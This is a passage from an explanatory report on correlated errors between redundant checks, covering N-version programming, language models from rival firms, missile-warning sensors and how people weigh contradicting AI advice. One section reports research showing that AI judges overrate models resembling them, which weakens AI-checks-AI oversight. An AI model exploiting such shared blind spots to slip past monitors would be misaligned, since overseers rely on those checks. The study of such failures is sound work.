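Distance between the programmers did little to prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of the same cases.

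Some of the shared faults were ordinary human mistakes. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Better-tested programs could then have fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

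The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced of them made shared mistakes too. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misrepresenting it. They had concluded only that calculations that assume the versions fail independently can overstate their combined reliability, not that multiple versions are useless.

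### Language models from different companies

A security organisation that wants a second opinion on a language model's output might buy a model from a competing company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models to see whether those from different companies make different errors.

They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and examined the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

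Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, but only by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A buyer who chose them for variety would have gained almost none on these questions.

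These percentages do not apply directly to a checkpoint. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so random choice is a low benchmark. And if systems can only flag or clear a bag, two systems that are both wrong about it must give the same answer. Checkpoint operators need to know how often both systems are wrong about the same bag.

Error consistency, an existing measure of similarity between models, comes closer to this:

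error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both systems are right or both are wrong. In the checkpoint example, two independent systems would agree on 82 of the 100 threats, with both catching 81 and both missing one. If they instead shared seven misses, both would catch 87 and they would agree on 94. The measure would then be (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, where zero means independence and one means identical errors.

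Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the measure to account for which wrong answer a model chose and how much probability it gave to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions made only a slight difference, and their preliminary analysis suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to avoid the trend.

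Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' answers, much like using one AI to check another. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found a likely reason. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models. A second system that judges this way would accept the errors it shares with the first system and object to the rest.

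Goel and colleagues measured correlations on multiple-choice tests and did not establish that similarity causes poor oversight. To establish this, researchers would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, which nobody can do reliably.

### Tests with newer models

Work from 2026 has repeated the finding with more recent models. The most relevant is *Taxi* (2026), which includes a computer security test. Four AI agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, judged whether the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for weaknesses were real or false alarms. This task is close to an officer's decision about a flagged bag.

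All four agents were wrong on 574 warnings. If each had erred independently at its own rate, all four would have been wrong on about 120. One collection of code accounted for roughly half of the shared errors, but without it the agents were still all wrong on 309 warnings, against an expected 65. The agents used identical tools and procedures, which may have caused some of the overlap. Organisations often give models the same tools and procedures when they connect several to one software platform.

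Other researchers express the problem as an effective number of votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, their combined verdict is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, even when they were unanimous. By the same formula, the two checkpoint systems that share 70% of their misses are worth about 1.2 systems on threats.

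Using a second model from a different family seems to be weak protection against shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models from the same family were not measurably more correlated than models from different families when they estimated unknown quantities. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which compared Qwen and Gemma judges, the larger Qwen model's errors were closer to the Gemma model's than to the smaller Qwen model's.

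That fact-checking experiment also compared six arrangements of models with the single judge that each would replace. The arrangement whose errors differed most from the judge's gained 10.0 points, and the one whose errors were most similar gained 3.0. The greatest difference in errors came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a decisive one. This pattern is promising, but it needs further testing because the experiment covered so few arrangements.

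Competing companies' models may make similar mistakes because the companies train them on much of the same text, train some models on the outputs of others, and use similar methods to shape their behaviour. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports these causes from an audit by Kuai and colleagues. It also assumes that progress removes a model's unique errors faster than those it shares with other models. This assumption resembles Knight and Leveson's suggestion about testing and would explain why the better models share more mistakes.

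The evidence is less uniform for the newest models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter benchmark that accounted for each model's tendency to choose particular wrong options. GPT-4.1 still shared wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than chance would predict. It also did so with Claude Opus 4.7, but that result was based on only 12 questions and was not statistically significant. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on false statements more often than chance would predict on all three datasets tested.

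*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement between models roughly tripled from the 2024 generation to the 2026 one. The study could not separate the effect of newer models from that of larger ones. The models' agreement with human readers grew at a similar rate, so some of the convergence may be harmless.

Asking a different model for a second review seems more useful than asking the same one twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate reviews by one model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. The comparison is only descriptive, because differences in how many problems each model reports can also lower the overlap.

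Picking the right answer out of the disagreement is harder. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted those that answered correctly.

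Voting is therefore a poor way to respond to a disagreement if someone can check the facts. Some older systems avoid choosing between the two outputs. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs gave different results. Opening the suitcase at a checkpoint also avoids that choice, and it provides new evidence.

### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

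Missile warning is a harder case, because a false alarm and a missed attack could both be catastrophic and officers have only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. The United States designed its system so that two physically different sensors could confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars track the missile itself. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe this "dual phenomenology" as a critical design feature and a cross-check on ambiguous data.

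Satellite heat sensors and radars are prone to different errors. Natural events in the atmosphere or on the ground can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but there is no missile for a radar to track. In October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile launch. No motor was burning, so a heat sensor had nothing to detect.

A month later, on 9 November, computers at the North American air defence command, NORAD, showed a massive Soviet attack. Bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who mistakenly put a training tape into a NORAD computer. The radar sites reported seeing no attack, and the organisation says that after six minutes satellite data had not confirmed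 any missiles.

The fault lay in the computer that combined the sensors' data, not in the sensors, and officers exposed it by checking the sensors directly. If the officers had received information only through that computer, the second type of sensor would not have protected them.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a similar weakness. The Strategic Air Command saw two submarine-launched missiles on its display, then more 18 seconds later, and its bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

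Hart and Goldwater list three observations that convinced officers the warning was false. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because satellites and some radars sent data directly to the command posts as well as to NORAD. Before the false warning, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Afterwards, he was told to compare the direct data with NORAD's under most conditions.

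On 26 September 1983, the software of a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that several missiles had been launched from the United States. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that the crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. They then looked at pictures from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false.

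A later investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the error to reflected sunlight. The contradiction came from a person looking at pictures from the same satellite system, so it was much less independent than a radar reading would have been. Petrov also drew on his beliefs that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable.

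Podvig considers it exaggerated to credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, as popular accounts do, because higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway, and Soviet procedure did not call for an immediate launch. The case still shows that a person who has the same sensor data as a machine can contradict it if she interprets the data differently and has other information that the machine lacks.

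In all three incidents, the contradicting evidence was the absence of a signal. A missing signal carries information only if the second source would have detected a real threat. Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles until late in their flight, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes would have meant little. A negative swab is good evidence against explosives but almost none against a knife.

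No attack took place in any of these incidents, so they cannot show whether waiting for a second sensor would have delayed the response to a real attack.

### What independence costs

An organisation can try to make a second source independent by changing its sensor, its training data, its method or the team that builds it.

| What differs | Main cost | Errors that may remain shared |
|---|---|---|
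| Sensor | Equipment, space and time for each item; the sensor may detect only some threats | Faults in shared computers or displays |
| Training data | Finding and labelling confirmed threats, which are rare | Threats that neither data set contains |
| Method | A second system to maintain, which may be less accurate | Threats that the shared image does not show |
| Team | Almost the full development cost again | Common misconceptions and faults in the shared specification |

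A different sensor changes the most, but using one on every bag is slow and expensive, so the checkpoint in the example swabs only a random sample. If it swabbed 5% of bags, even a perfect test would find only about one in twenty of the threats it could detect. A second model can examine every image at little extra cost, so a checkpoint may have to choose between weak checks on all its bags and strong checks on a few.

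Developing several versions of a program separately has become cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models can write the code. But if similar models write all the versions, the programs could contain the same errors.

People's errors may be less correlated than those of AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average error correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions. A human judgement is independent only if the person forms it before seeing the AI's answer. If the two then disagree, a tiebreaker may have to decide between them.

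An independent second system is useful only if it also has some accuracy. A coin toss is independent of the first system, but it flags half the threats and half the harmless items, so its likelihood ratio is one and its disagreement carries no information. A second system that is less accurate than the first can still be useful if it catches threats that the first one misses and flags a much larger share of threats than of harmless items.

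Knight and Leveson recommend deliberately preventing shared failures rather than hoping that separate teams will make different mistakes. Hardware engineers do this by looking for ways several components could fail together and changing the design to prevent them. A checkpoint could do the same by listing the threats its X-ray model misses and choosing a second source that detects them. An opponent may still find a way to deceive both systems at once.

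Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, because the failures are too rare to observe. A checkpoint trial could not prove independence either, but it could expose a serious lack of it. In a trial with 100 known threats, the two systems in the example would miss about one together if their errors were independent and seven if they shared 70% of their misses.

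### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 requires the second system to differ enough from the first to justify the extra false alarms, but the two need not be completely independent. A second system that shares 70% of the first one's misses still catches the other 30%, which would otherwise have passed. Whether the difference is enough depends on the pair of systems and the threats they face.

There is strong evidence that two language models do not make independent errors just because they come from different companies. The evidence is weaker for image models at a checkpoint because most of the recent experiments used text, and two X-ray models might share more errors than language models do, or fewer. Until a trial on known threats shows otherwise, it is sensible to assume that models trained on similar images will miss many of the same threats.

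The premise is much safer when the second system is a different physical sensor, as long as that sensor can detect the threat in question and its result reaches the operator by a separate route. The swab test can detect explosives, but whether its result reaches the operator separately depends on the checkpoint's wiring and software, which a buyer comparing sensors could easily forget to ask about.

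## How people decide when two systems disagree

Premise 3 is that if the positive swab result reaches the officer after the AI has cleared the suitcase, she uses the disagreement well. The simplest contradiction is a verdict such as "flag" or "clear" with no argument behind it. Most research on how people handle contradictory advice comes from one kind of experiment.

### Judge, see advice, judge again

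In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and may then keep or change her answer. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can tell whether the advice helped.

Studies need to record participants' answers before they see the AI's, because a participant whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed it or thought the same all along. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) explains that recording this first answer separates people who recognised good advice from people who happened to agree with it.

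Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring reliance with two rates, which cover only the cases where the advice contradicts the first answer:

correction rate = wrong first answers changed after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

retention rate = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

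Researchers usually call the correction rate relative AI reliance and the retention rate relative self-reliance. An officer who always follows the advice has a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of zero, and one who never changes her mind has the reverse. Neither rate means much by itself, because appropriate reliance is the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference, as defined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures.

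Adding the two rates gives a rough test of that ability. Suppose an officer has no idea who is right and changes her answer at random in 30% of conflicts. She will correct 30% of her wrong answers and keep 70% of her right ones, for a total of 100%. Switching at random in 80% of conflicts would give the same total. Only a total above 100% suggests that she can tell good advice from bad.

### Second opinions on film reviews

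*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports an early direct test of what happens when a second opinion can contradict an AI. Online workers read 20 film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI that was right on 15 of the 20 gave its answer at the start, as it would at many checkpoints. Because participants recorded no answer before seeing the AI's, the researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they rejected.

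The first experiment had 428 participants. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw a second opinion on every review, from workers who had judged the reviews earlier without the AI. The second opinions matched the AI's answers on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

Second opinions made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. In the high-agreement group, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the rise in under-reliance lowered accuracy by about 4.6 points, while the fall in over-reliance raised it by 3. The overall differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant.

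At those rates, a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about a third of cases. The checkpoint AI in the earlier example is wrong on 5% of items, so a second opinion would lower accuracy there. Checkpoint staff might still accept that in exchange for fewer misses, but they would have to do many needless searches.

The result was poor partly because many of the second opinions were wrong. The agreement figures that Lu and colleagues report imply that the high-agreement workers were right on about 72% of the reviews, the middle group on 52% and the low-agreement group on 42%, which is worse than chance. When a low-agreement worker contradicted the AI, the AI was right 74% of the time, close to its usual 75%. Those disagreements therefore gave almost no information about whether the AI was right, yet the participants who saw them relied on the AI least.

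Disagreements with the high-agreement workers were more informative, raising the chance that the AI was wrong from 25% to 43%. Even then, someone who could not judge the review herself would have done better to follow the AI. Participants reacted to these disagreements in much the same way whether the AI was right or wrong. The regression results imply that a typical participant followed a correct AI answer 87% of the time without a second opinion and 67% when a high-agreement worker contradicted it. For wrong answers, the figure fell from 79% to 55%.

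The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the stated source of the second opinions mattered. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the opinions came from another worker and others that they came from another AI, although workers had written all of them. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them.

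Other evidence on whether the source of advice affects how people use it is mixed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) presents earlier data in which people updated their beliefs similarly whether advice was labelled as human or AI. But in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students detecting machine-written passages in news articles gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT than to advice from other students. The advice really did come from these different sources, and ChatGPT's was better. The students improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it, so relying on an adviser's reputation would help an officer only as far as that reputation was deserved.

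The third experiment had 336 participants, and those outside the control group could press a button to request a second opinion. Only about a third of them ever did. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance rose, while over-reliance and accuracy did not change significantly.

Results were more encouraging for the 31 people who requested at least one opinion from a high-agreement worker. Lu and colleagues paired each of them with a similar person from the control group. Those who requested opinions followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for the control group members, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but this difference could be due to chance. The 44 people who requested opinions from low-agreement workers became more likely to reject the AI's right answers.

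People who choose to ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits cannot remove. They were also only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, they requested opinions on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. A request button looks promising, but it depends on operators suspecting an error before anything contradicts the AI.

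### Panels of one, three and five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the full judge-adviser design and showed people advice from several AIs at once. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases from one of three tasks. Participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

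The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%, but they were wrong on different cases. Participants saw each tree's answer with a short explanation, which a language model wrote from the tree's main reasons. The participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

Of the 348 participants, 260 were in the main comparison and received advice from one, three or five AIs. On two of the tasks, participants gave better final answers with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

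The gain is small given how accurate the advisers were. On the dating task, the typical participant with three advisers did slightly worse than they would have by copying any single adviser in every case.

The advisers' level of agreement had a much larger effect than their number. Each table cell gives the correction rate followed by the retention rate, both measured against the majority's answer.

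| How the advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to none | 90%, 21% | 54%, 42% | 59%, 32% |
| Two to one | 46%, 60% | 31%, 75% | 37%, 65% |
| Five to none | 99%, 20% | 68%, 58% | 63%, 44% |
| Four to one | 80%, 51% | 35%, 50% | 43%, 62% |
| Three to two | 31%, 68% | 22%, 84% | 24%, 67% |

Unanimous advice was hard to resist. When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had been right at first kept their answer only 21% of the time. Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them usually helped, but it left people vulnerable to mistakes that all the advisers shared.

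People switched to the majority's answer less often when one adviser dissented. On the reoffending task, when most of a five-adviser panel contradicted them, participants switched 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 38% if one adviser dissented. The rate fell from 65% to 42% on the dating task, while the smaller drop on the income task was not significant. Final answers were still better than first answers on all three tasks when the panel split four to one or two to one.

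Three-to-two splits brought no significant improvement on any task. In theory, if the advisers' errors are independent, a three-to-two majority should help as much as a single adviser, because two votes on each side cancel out. But participants corrected only 22–31% of their wrong answers after a three-to-two majority, compared with 36–59% after advice from one AI. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because the advisers probably split on the harder cases, where the majority was less reliable.

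Most of the totals in the table are within ten points of 100%, which is about what random switching would produce. The totals are rough because some cells rest on few cases and participants varied widely. Across whole panels, when a participant's first answer conflicted with the majority, their final answer was right between 46% and 60% of the time, depending on the task and the number of advisers, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Agreement among the advisers changed how willing people were to switch, but did little to help them switch when they should.

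### Why people switch or stay

Many of Lu's participants seem to have treated disagreement as a general warning about the AI. People who saw second opinions followed the AI's wrong answers less, even when the second opinion agreed with them. If participants had reacted only to the review in front of them, that agreement would have left their reliance on the AI unchanged or raised it. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the overall rate of disagreement to estimate the AI's accuracy, which takes less effort than working out who is right each time.

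The same effect could occur at a checkpoint. If a second scanner often raises false alarms on bags the first AI cleared, officers may come to distrust all the first AI's clearances, which would not help them judge a particular suitcase.

Conformity has the opposite effect, drawing people towards the majority. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people assume that the majority is probably right, from normative conformity, in which they go along with it to avoid standing out. Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants described each kind, but participants reported little pressure on average. Only three of 18 correlations between people's impressions of the AIs and their tendency to switch were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

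The other 88 participants saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, which also suggests that participants treated the majority view more as evidence than as social pressure.

Disagreement among the advisers confused some participants, one of whom wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me." Confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after two-to-one splits on all three tasks, and it also fell after three-to-two splits on two of them. Lower confidence can be useful if it leads someone to look again, but the participants had no further information to examine.

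People who are confused can fall back on their first answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how often this happens by reanalysing ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. When AI advice contradicted people's first answers, they adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer.

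The order of events probably explains much of the difference between this stubbornness and the automation bias in the flight experiments. People who see the machine's output first may never form their own view, but once they have committed to an answer, they have something to defend. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also reports that responses to contradictory advice vary from person to person and depend on people's own confidence, which may be misplaced.

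People do not always dislike being contradicted. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants often preferred an AI adviser that shared their values but recommended a different decision. They were making personal and moral choices, many of which had no right answer, so their preference is little evidence about accuracy. It does suggest that people will listen to an objection if they can recognise the reasons behind it, which a bare verdict does not provide.

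### Combining the outputs by formula

If people switch almost at random, an organisation could combine the two outputs by formula and give the operator only the result. When the systems' errors are independent, the calculation is short:

odds of a threat = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio of the first output × likelihood ratio of the second output

At the checkpoint, the base-rate odds of a threat are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratios are 0.10/0.95 for the first AI's clearance and 18 for the second AI's flag. Multiplying all three gives odds of 1 to 527, which matches the earlier count of one threat in 528 disagreements. Searching the bag is worthwhile if a missed threat is more than 527 times as harmful as a needless search. An officer who sees one "clear" and one "flag" could easily think the chances were about even.

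The formula is consistent and unaffected by fatigue, but its accuracy depends on the numbers put into it. In the earlier example, the shared misses would make the true chance of a threat only about a third of the formula's answer. Few organisations know their base rates or shared errors precisely, and a smuggler's new method makes the old figures wrong without anyone noticing.

Berger and colleagues tested a simple rule in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among the three, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

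In all ten datasets, this rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The advantage comes from the disputed cases. On average, the AI contradicted the first person in about 34 of every 100 cases and was right in 21 of those. The table applies Berger and colleagues' average rates to these 34 cases and adds two simpler rules for comparison.

| How the dispute is settled | Right answers where the AI was right (21 cases) | Right answers where the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
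|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the person's first answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person decides after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A tiebreaker decides without seeing it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| Always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On these averages, the people who saw advice would have done better by always following the AI, because they lost more by rejecting its right answers than they gained by rejecting its wrong ones. The tiebreaker did no better overall than always following the AI, but it caught almost half of the AI's errors.

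The column for the AI's errors matters most for security work, because an organisation adds a contradicting source to catch those errors. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rule was about 12 points less accurate than showing advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working without AI. A case that misleads both the AI and one person is often difficult for the next person too. The rule caught a larger share of positive cases, such as cancers, in every dataset, but mainly because it accepted more of the AI's correct answers.

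Berger and colleagues calculated these results from judgements people had already made, so nobody served as a tiebreaker. A real tiebreaker would know the case was in dispute and might look harder. The rule also needs a second person for 22–49% of cases, and it fails if the people are poor judges. It did worse than some forms of advice with explanations on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

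There is therefore a good case for using formulas to decide how much weight to give two machines whose error rates are known. The case for leaving people out is much weaker. The rule that beat advice in all ten datasets depended on human judgements, and it worked because people made those judgements before they saw the AI's answer.

### What only the operator knows

A formula can combine only the information that someone puts into it. An officer may know that the traveller works at a quarry and has a letter from his employer, which makes the positive swab less alarming. Or she may have noticed that he gave two different accounts of who packed the suitcase. Similarly, a network analyst may know that colleagues are running a simulated attack that afternoon, which neither detection system has a record of.

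The size of the effect depends on how closely the information is tied to real threats. Suppose, for illustration, that conflicting accounts were ten times as common among people carrying threats as among other travellers. For a bag on which the two AIs disagreed, the chance of a threat would rise from one in 528 to about one in 54. An organisation could ask the officer to record the fact and let the formula include it, so that it gets its proper weight without her doing the arithmetic. This works only for facts the designers expected, so she also needs to be able to overrule the result when she knows something they didn't expect.

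Operators can also overestimate what they know. If the officer has a bad feeling about a bag because of a dark shape on the X-ray, she is relying on the same image that the AI examined. Counting that evidence again adds nothing unless she can see something in the image that the AI could not. Petrov's beliefs about how a real attack would look, by contrast, did not come from the satellite data. An operator who rejects a combined result should be able to name the fact that the formula left out.

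In most of these experiments, people could add little except their own reading of evidence the AI also had. Lu's participants read the same reviews as the AI, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants saw the same profiles that the decision trees used. In one of the skin-cancer datasets, dermatologists judged each lesion from a single image and could not examine the patient. These studies therefore probably understate what a well-informed operator can contribute.

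### From crowdworkers to security staff

Lu's participants spent about five to eight seconds on each review. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, too long to read in that time, so most participants must have skimmed or guessed. They could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, and a mistake harmed no one. Their behaviour is decent evidence of how people use a second opinion when they are hurrying through a dull task and barely look at the evidence. Some screening shifts may resemble that, but an air-defence crew or a detective with a disputed face match would probably behave differently.

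Tsuchiya and Baba's participants worked for about 50 minutes and had to identify the reasons in each piece of advice, so they at least read it. But they were amateurs predicting Americans' 1994 incomes.

The doctors in Berger's reanalysis are closer to security staff because, like baggage screeners, they are trained to search images for something dangerous. In two of the datasets, 129 dermatologists judged skin lesions. In two more, ten experts with at least five years' experience and 11 less experienced people looked for lesions during colonoscopies. The tiebreaker rule did better than advice in all four, and the tendency to stick with a first answer appeared in every dataset.

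Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences between high and low performers in how well they told right AI advice from wrong. They used the five datasets in which the same people judged cases with and without AI, and divided those people into three groups by how well they performed alone. The best performers made better decisions overall. Training officers to read X-rays better would still be worthwhile, but it may not teach them when to believe a second scanner.

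Doctors are also an imperfect substitute for screening officers. The AIs in these datasets were wrong in 23% of cases on average, far more often than the checkpoint AI in the example. A screening officer also works under time pressure and may face an opponent who designed the bag to deceive her. But she can call for another test, while participants in the experiments had to choose one of two answers.

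### Premise 3 when the operator sees only verdicts

A second opinion reliably made Lu's participants less willing to accept the AI's answer, and one dissenter in a panel often weakened the majority's influence. If an organisation wants only to stop operators from accepting everything the first system outputs, a contradiction alone can be enough.

A second opinion does much less to help people decide which system is right. In Lu's experiments, people rejected good outputs along with bad ones. In Tsuchiya and Baba's, they did little better than chance, and in Berger's datasets they got fewer answers right than if they had always followed the AI. Premise 3 therefore mostly fails as a claim about choosing between two verdicts, at least when the operator has no information of her own.

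The premise is more plausible if the operator doesn't have to choose between the two systems. A bare verdict is a reasonable signal to stop and get better evidence, and the officer with the positive swab can open the suitcase. How often she can do this depends on how many false alarms the second source raises. A face match at a crowded station or an aircraft closing on a ship may leave no time for another test, and then a "flag" from one system and a "clear" from the other give the operator very little basis for a decision.

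## Systems that argue the other side

If the second source gives reasons for its verdict, the operator can check them against the evidence, which should make premise 3 easier to satisfy. But a wrong argument can be convincing, and AI systems are now very good at convincing people.

### Four designs for one judgement

Suppose satellite images show 60 tanks and trucks leaving a base and driving towards a border. An AI that monitors the images concludes that the column is going to an exercise. An intelligence analyst has to decide whether to accept this or warn her government of a possible attack. Four kinds of system could help her question the AI's conclusion.

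A critic looks for faults in the AI's conclusion and the evidence behind it. It might report that the AI relied on a similar movement by a column last autumn, although that column had no field hospital and this one does. If the reasoning is sound, a good critic reports no fault.

A devil's advocate always argues for the opposite conclusion, so here it would make the best case it could for an attack.

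In a debate, one model argues that the column is going to an exercise and another argues that it is preparing to attack. Each answers the other's points over several rounds. The analyst reads the exchange and decides.

In the fourth design, the analyst names the possibilities she is considering, such as an exercise, an attack or a show of force, and the tool sets out the evidence for and against each without making a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this "evaluative AI".

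### Explanations from the first system

Having the first system explain its answers would be a simpler remedy, but it can make over-reliance worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations led people to rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones.

An explanation of why the column is going to an exercise gives the analyst only reasons to expect an exercise, and no other possibility to compare it with. Miller argues that recommendations make people fixate on one possibility, and that explanations do little to prevent this because many people barely engage with them. Those who do engage can become overconfident, even when the explanation contains no useful information.

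Some explanations do help people catch errors. In the same 2025 experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or came with clickable sources. Research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that an explanation prevents blind acceptance only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to last autumn's satellite images would do this, unlike a fluent paragraph about how armies train.

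An opposing explanation can help for the same reason. It can direct the analyst to evidence the first system left out, such as the field hospital, which she can then look for in the image. If she can't check the evidence, she must guess between two plausible accounts.

### A devil's advocate in group discussions

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, as a devil's advocate. They put 350 people into 120 small groups and asked each group to predict whether eight defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case in a text chat. The researchers deliberately excluded Black defendants with few earlier offences from the AI's training data, so it predicted their reoffending poorly.

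Chiang and colleagues tested four versions of the devil's advocate. Each opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's majority view, and either posted three short objections at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion. Only the version that opposed the AI and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With four versions compared on three measures, chance could easily produce one result this close to the threshold.

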